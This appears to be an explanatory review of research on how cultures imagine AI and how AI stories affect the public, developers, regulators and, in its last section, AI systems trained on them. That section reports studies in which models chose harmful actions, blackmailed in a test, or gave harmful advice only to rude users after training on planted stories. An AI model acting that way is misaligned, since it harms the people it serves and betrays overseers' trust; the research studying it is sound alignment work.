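The American computer scientist Rosalind Picard proposed affective computing in 1995. Engineers in this field often rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere show six basic emotions in their faces. Ekman's detailed system for coding facial movements is easy to turn into software, which helps explain its popularity. Critics reply that a camera records only the outward signs of a feeling and does not detect the feeling itself.

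Kansei engineering grew out of a programme that Mitsuo Nagamachi started at Hiroshima University in 1970. *Kansei* roughly means "sensibility". Kansei engineers try to design products that people find comfortable or pleasing, and many treat feeling as arising between a person, an object and their surroundings.

White and Katsuno set up this contrast between a West that measures universal emotions and a sensitive Japan in order to get beyond it. Several Japanese robots, including SoftBank's Pepper and Sony's robot dog Aibo, also draw on Ekman's theory. Early kansei projects measured stress hormones in saliva, much as an affective computing laboratory might. The word *kansei* itself began as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*.

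White and Katsuno met kansei researchers who contrasted Japanese heart with Western rationality. Some Japanese academics chose to leave "kansei" untranslated, and colleagues worried that this was "self-Orientalising", meaning that the Japanese were adopting an exotic image of themselves. White and Katsuno don't deny that Japanese engineers have done distinctive work, but their article makes the contrast with the Terminator look naive, because it shows that engineers and government agencies use the image of a robot-loving Japan while colleagues dispute it.

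### The Middle East and North Africa

Self-Orientalising also came up at the Cairo workshop, but the borrowed image there was discouraging. Dihal and colleagues, who also wrote the book's chapter on the region, argue that its people have absorbed a Western account in which their societies declined from the thirteenth century to the early nineteenth. The modern version is the "technology desert", the belief that the region lacks resources and ideas. In this image, wealthy Gulf cities are the oasis, but their governments hire Western designers for flagship projects and address much of their publicity to English speakers.

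The team replies partly with historical examples. "The City of Brass", a tale in the *1001 Nights*, features a brass horseman who directs travellers, and three brothers in medieval Baghdad described how to build nearly a hundred automata. The recent examples are more persuasive. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End") is set in Jerusalem in 2120 and borrows heavily from *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, but in its future the United States has broken up and Arab states have captured the city. *Speculative Data Futures* is a set of three stories by Arab women. In one, Syrians rebuild their country from refugees' memories, collected through implanted chips. Another concerns an Egyptian government database of sexual harassment. The danger in such a story comes from what people will do with the data rather than from a machine rebelling.

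Islam was almost absent from the workshop. The only explicit mention was an unanswered question about whether driverless cars could comply with Sharia law. The team suggests that Westerners expect religion to dominate any discussion in the region, while participants were more worried about inequality. That is plausible, but a single day's discussion among invited experts is limited evidence.

The team also found that people in the region often imagine robots as servants, usually female domestic helpers. This fits badly with Dihal's abstract for *Imagining AI*, a talk for the Centre for Data, Culture & Society in Edinburgh. In it, Dihal says that people in the Anglophone West have imagined AI as a tool for making women and servants of colour obsolete, and offers the rest of the world's stories as alternatives. But stories from outside the West can keep the same hierarchy, and Dihal's own readings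 of *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* show that Western stories can attack it.

The weakest part of the report is its conclusion about influence. Dihal and colleagues argue that stories have a significant effect on technology in the region, but that the effect is "less explicit" than in the English-speaking world. Researchers therefore have to look at start-ups and online communities as well as novels and films. This makes the claim very hard to disprove, because a start-up can serve as evidence where there are few stories.

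### Indigenous AI

Jason Edward Lewis, who wrote the chapter "Imagining Indigenous AI", argues in a talk, *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences*, that the AI industry and its academic partners have less of an ethics problem than an "epistemology problem", meaning a problem with their idea of what knowing is. He says they assume that the knower is a selfish individual, while Indigenous frameworks place knowing in a web of relationships among humans and non-humans.

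If people disagree about what intelligence is, they will also disagree about which stories count as AI narratives. This challenges the Cambridge work more deeply than a list of neglected novels does.

Lewis also considers biased software a symptom of the same narrow idea of knowledge, but this claim is harder to establish. Natale and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that most of the data companies use to train AI came from a very homogeneous group of people. A company could broaden its data without changing its theory of knowledge, and it would be useful to know how much bias remained.

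### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers have mostly praised *Imagining AI*. In *Critical Humanities*, Oudghiri (2023) called it an "invaluable resource" for newcomers and specialists. The endorsements on the 2025 paperback are equally positive, though publishers choose endorsements to promote books.

Ho and Hoang, two philosophers in Hanoi whose review later appeared in *AI and Society*, say the book succeeds in promoting a plurality of views. They particularly like Shuang Chimu's Chinese story "The Rooster Prince", in which the three laws of robotics require robots to observe propriety. The section on Southeast Asia leaves out Vietnam, but they do not object to this.

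Ho and Hoang's main worry is about the world outside the book, where they fear that Western stories and the rapid spread of AI products will crowd out other cultures' ideas until only one or two perspectives remain. They list events such as the European Union's AI Act and the launch of new generative AI products as signs of a unifying trend. These are actions by governments and companies, and they don't show that people in different countries have begun to imagine AI in the same way.

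### Does sorting by region create new stereotypes?

Stronger objections to the book's plan come from people writing about culture more generally. Natale and colleagues warn against two opposite errors: universalism, which treats AI as if it had no culture, and cultural essentialism, which reduces each culture to a stereotype. Giving each region its own chapter corrects the first error but risks the second. White and Katsuno cite the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod's argument that the idea of "culture" separates people in ways that imply a hierarchy, but they would keep the idea and use it in more varied ways.

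Two chapter titles differ in scope between Oxford University Press's Indian catalogue and the book's contents list. The catalogue lists Cave and Dihal's chapter on the United States as "How Hollywood Imagines AI", while the book calls it "How America Imagines AI". The second title is broader, because Hollywood is an industry and most Americans have no say in what it produces. For Macarena Areco's chapter, the catalogue has the broader title, which covers Latin American science fiction, while the book's title covers only Chilean science fiction.

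The Middle East and North Africa report handles the problem better than its title would suggest. It acknowledges that "Middle East" is a Eurocentric term but keeps it because international organisations use it. It distinguishes the rich Gulf states from countries like Egypt and Tunisia, and notes that much fiction uses Modern Standard Arabic, which excludes people who cannot read, while television relies on local dialects. Class and education therefore affect who gets to imagine the future within a single country. A regional heading does little harm in a report this detailed, but the summaries that reach journalists rarely include such detail, as the example of Doraemon shows.

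### Hollywood's reach

A study of Hollywood films is less parochial than it looks if people all over the world watch them, and there is some evidence that they do. Dihal and colleagues report that imports such as *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* dominate over underfunded local productions in the Arab world, and that even the French government's AI strategy refers to English-language science fiction.

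But Hollywood has competition from Japanese cartoons, which have also been popular on Arab television. The team's main example, though, is *Grendizer*, whose giant robot has a pilot inside and so barely counts as an intelligent machine. Viewers can also use imported stories for their own purposes. The makers of *Al Nihaya*, for example, knew Hollywood films well and used them to imagine America's collapse.

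The Hollywood films discussed in the early studies circulate far beyond the English-speaking countries, which partly answers the charge that those studies covered too little. But wide distribution does not justify generalising about audiences, because it does not show how people in Cairo or Tokyo understood the films. Hollywood's reach also creates a difficulty for *Imagining AI*. The publisher writes both that Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI "in the English-speaking West and beyond" and that visions of AI "vary greatly" across traditions. Both can be true if the variety lies mainly in older or less popular works, but those works would then be weaker evidence of what most people now expect from AI.

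## Surveys, interviews and experiments on the effects of AI stories

To show that a story about AI had an effect, researchers have to compare people who encountered it with similar people who did not. If the groups differ in what they believe, build or regulate, the story is a plausible cause. Medical researchers test drugs in much the same way, but stories are harder to test.

Surveys of viewers are hard to interpret because people choose what they watch. Someone who has seen every *Terminator* film was probably already interested in robots, so if fans fear AI more or less than other people do, the films may not be the reason. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding at random who watches what. But a story may also influence people who never saw it. A student in Budapest told interviewers, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it". If the student is right, the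 people in an experiment's comparison group have also absorbed some of the story, and the experimenter will underestimate its effect. Stories may also affect people slowly, through hundreds of hours of television over many years, and no experiment lasts that long.

Researchers have therefore mostly measured easier things, such as what people believe about AI, which films they mention, or how they answer questions right after watching a film.

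### What the British public thought of the eight statements

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal used an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI rated their feelings about eight statements from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), with one statement for each hope and fear in Cave and Dihal's scheme. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

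| Statement, in brief | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
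| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Cave and Dihal classify dominance and gratification as hopes, but most Britons with strong feelings about them were worried.

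The wording affects some of these figures. The obsolescence statement mentioned "jobs, relationships and socialising", so it overlapped with alienation. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal acknowledge that this overlap was an oversight. The uprising statement was only that computers might become more powerful than humans, which a person can worry about without expecting a robot revolt.

The survey measures how people feel about these ideas, but not where they got them. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", which could mean a film, a news report or a chat with a neighbour. Fear of obsolescence might also come from experience, for example if a machine took over someone's job.

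The only direct evidence about fiction comes from an open question that asked people to describe AI as they would to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, fourteen mentioned fiction. Six of them named Spielberg's *A.I.*, two *The Terminator* and one *I, Robot*. This may be the British survey Dihal was referring to on the podcast, although the last two films came up only three times in total. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal considered the number of references to fiction too small to support any conclusion about its influence.

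### Do science fiction fans see technology differently?

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans for a 2018 study, which they summarised for the website Good Authority. They asked respondents which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to kill. The people who had seen the most science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons.

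In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 US adults, by contrast, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to a computer.

Both results are correlations, so they don't show whether science fiction shaped these attitudes. Films about killer robots might turn viewers against autonomous weapons, and stories about digital immortality might make uploading attractive. But people who already like futuristic technology may simply watch more science fiction, and fans may dislike autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to films. The results also concern different technologies, so neither is strong evidence about attitudes to AI in general.

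In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 US adults about AI in general in March 2020, then questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. This let them test whether watching science fiction predicted a change in support for AI. The result is better evidence than a single survey because it accounts for what people thought at the start. It still can't rule out that something else, such as a new job, led some people both to watch science fiction and to become more supportive of AI.

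Overall, Brewer and colleagues found no relationship between watching science fiction and support for AI, either at the start or in how people's views changed. They did find relationships within particular groups:

- Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans had a predicted support score of 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.30 for people who did not watch it.
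- Among science fiction fans, those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did.

A reader could cite the first result to argue that science fiction makes people like AI, or the second to argue the opposite. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage helped fans dismiss the menacing films, while people dwelt on those films in conversation. That is plausible, but the researchers did not know which films people had watched or what they had said to each other. These combinations of habits also explained only about one additional percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes.

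Brewer and colleagues also asked respondents what first came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the Terminator or Skynet, the computer in those films. People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others, after the researchers controlled for other differences. Frequent viewers were also no more likely to describe AI as a danger or a catastrophe.

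### How people use films to imagine the future

Interviewers can find out more about how people use the films they know. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or engineering. They spoke to 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

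Students easily imagined bad futures, describing everything in flames, people fighting robots, and machine dictatorships. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer or more ordinary, with better healthcare and education, or a house where everything works like a robot vacuum cleaner. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures.

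Most of the students, however, thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem, and they tended to put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. Only two considered it highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI.

Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that those seven might still be drawing on it. But mentioning science fiction is a weak sign of influence. People say "Big Brother" when they talk about surveillance because everyone understands the phrase, whatever first made them worry.

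The interviews also cannot establish that films caused the imagination gap, because they had no comparison group of students who had grown up without such films. Disasters may simply be easier to describe than contentment. One student thought there were more dark films because they have more potential for drama than a vision "where everyone is happy". That lack of drama could also make a good future hard to describe, even for someone who had never seen a film.

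Vicsek and Pinter also see some support for the worry that dramatic, distant dangers distract people from present ones, because students said less about biased algorithms or misinformation than about machine uprisings. But the interview questions were about the next 50 to 100 years, which encourages answers about the distant future.

The second group of students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools like ChatGPT, and talked more about misinformation and jobs. This fits the 2018 report's argument that people turn to stories when they know little about the technology. If that argument is right, films may already be having less influence on public expectations, at least among people who use AI every day.

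### Experiments with films and headlines

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of a whole film by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. In the comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. The students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people after watching the film and again about two weeks later.

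Those who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one at either time.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from an indirect path, that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted better with their own values, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. Random assignment supports only the first step. The other two are correlations with the same weakness as the surveys of science fiction fans, since a student who already liked robots might score highly on all three measures.

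Appel and colleagues point out that 56 people may have been too few to detect a small overall effect. They also suggest that a clearer idea of care robots could put some people off. The film's robot is friendly, so the experiment doesn't test how *The Terminator* affects its viewers.

Other experiments have found that fiction affects readers, though not always in the ways critics expect. Appel and colleagues cite two examples. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than those who read a leaflet about it. In the other, readers used information from a fantasy story to answer questions about the real world, but they relied less on it than on information from a story with an ordinary setting. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) covers three experiments on dystopian fiction in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical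 political action, especially violence, but there was no evidence that they reduced trust in politics.

Young and Carpenter also included an experiment in their survey, asking half the sample about films before autonomous weapons and the other half afterwards. Being reminded of science fiction made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". Among the most devoted fans, though, those who were reminded were more strongly opposed to the weapons. The order of the questions did not depend on people's tastes, so this is better evidence of influence than the fans' opposition alone. But the finding applies to a small group, and a question about films is a much weaker stimulus than a film.

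Pictures may have more effect when paired with an argument. In a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, support for AI was lowest among people who saw images of menacing AI, such as Skynet, with text presenting AI as a danger, and highest among those who saw friendly robots with text about social progress.

The best evidence on distraction is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated how serious or likely various outcomes were.

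In the first and third experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people generally considered more likely than catastrophe. The strongest sign that the headlines distracted readers from present harms came in the second experiment, where they lowered ratings of those harms' impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in their third and largest experiment.

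This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes individuals forget about bias or job losses. It counts against Hermann's worry about distraction and the similar view of specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from message testing, that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. But reading five headlines is different from watching films, and it cannot reproduce the effects of years of exposure.

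### Developers and regulators

All of these studies test the public route, and there is much less evidence for the other two. Appel and colleagues write that the evidence for fiction's influence on inventors is mostly anecdotal. They cite case studies of aviation pioneers who were inspired by stories of space travel, and an account of how cyberpunk novels gave virtual reality researchers questions to work on. Such cases make the developer route credible but cannot show how often it operates, because they leave out people who read the same fiction and went into other work.

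*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) shows that AI experts can be studied by experiment. It randomly assigned them one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose text is a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention human extinction. All four are non-fiction, and the aim was to see how experts react to different arguments. Finding out whether a story changes what experts go on to build would require following them for years.

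To study how AI stories affect regulators, researchers have to trace decisions through documents and interviews. Carpenter notes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars have often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examined it with observational data. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. Campaigners are closer to policymaking than the public is, but they only press governments to act. Her survey with Young suggests that the phrase "killer robots" does not in itself turn the public against the weapons. If the phrase helps the campaign, it may be by attracting journalists or diplomats.

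Whether institutions are distracted is a separate question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a committee that spends a hearing on one has less time for the other. Nobody has yet shown that stories, rather than experts' arguments or companies' lobbying, determine how committees spend that time.

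### Stories in training data

Stories could also affect AI systems without changing anyone's mind, because companies train language models on text that includes fiction about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several models from scratch and made them choose between acceptable and harmful actions. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding texts about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and adding texts about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. But fiction was only one kind of text they added, and after further training, the model given texts about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the company's principles and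 stories about admirable AI. They think the model probably learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from AI, but they didn't test this. Stories about humans can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model on 6,000 such stories, including 100 in which a helpful character gives harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.
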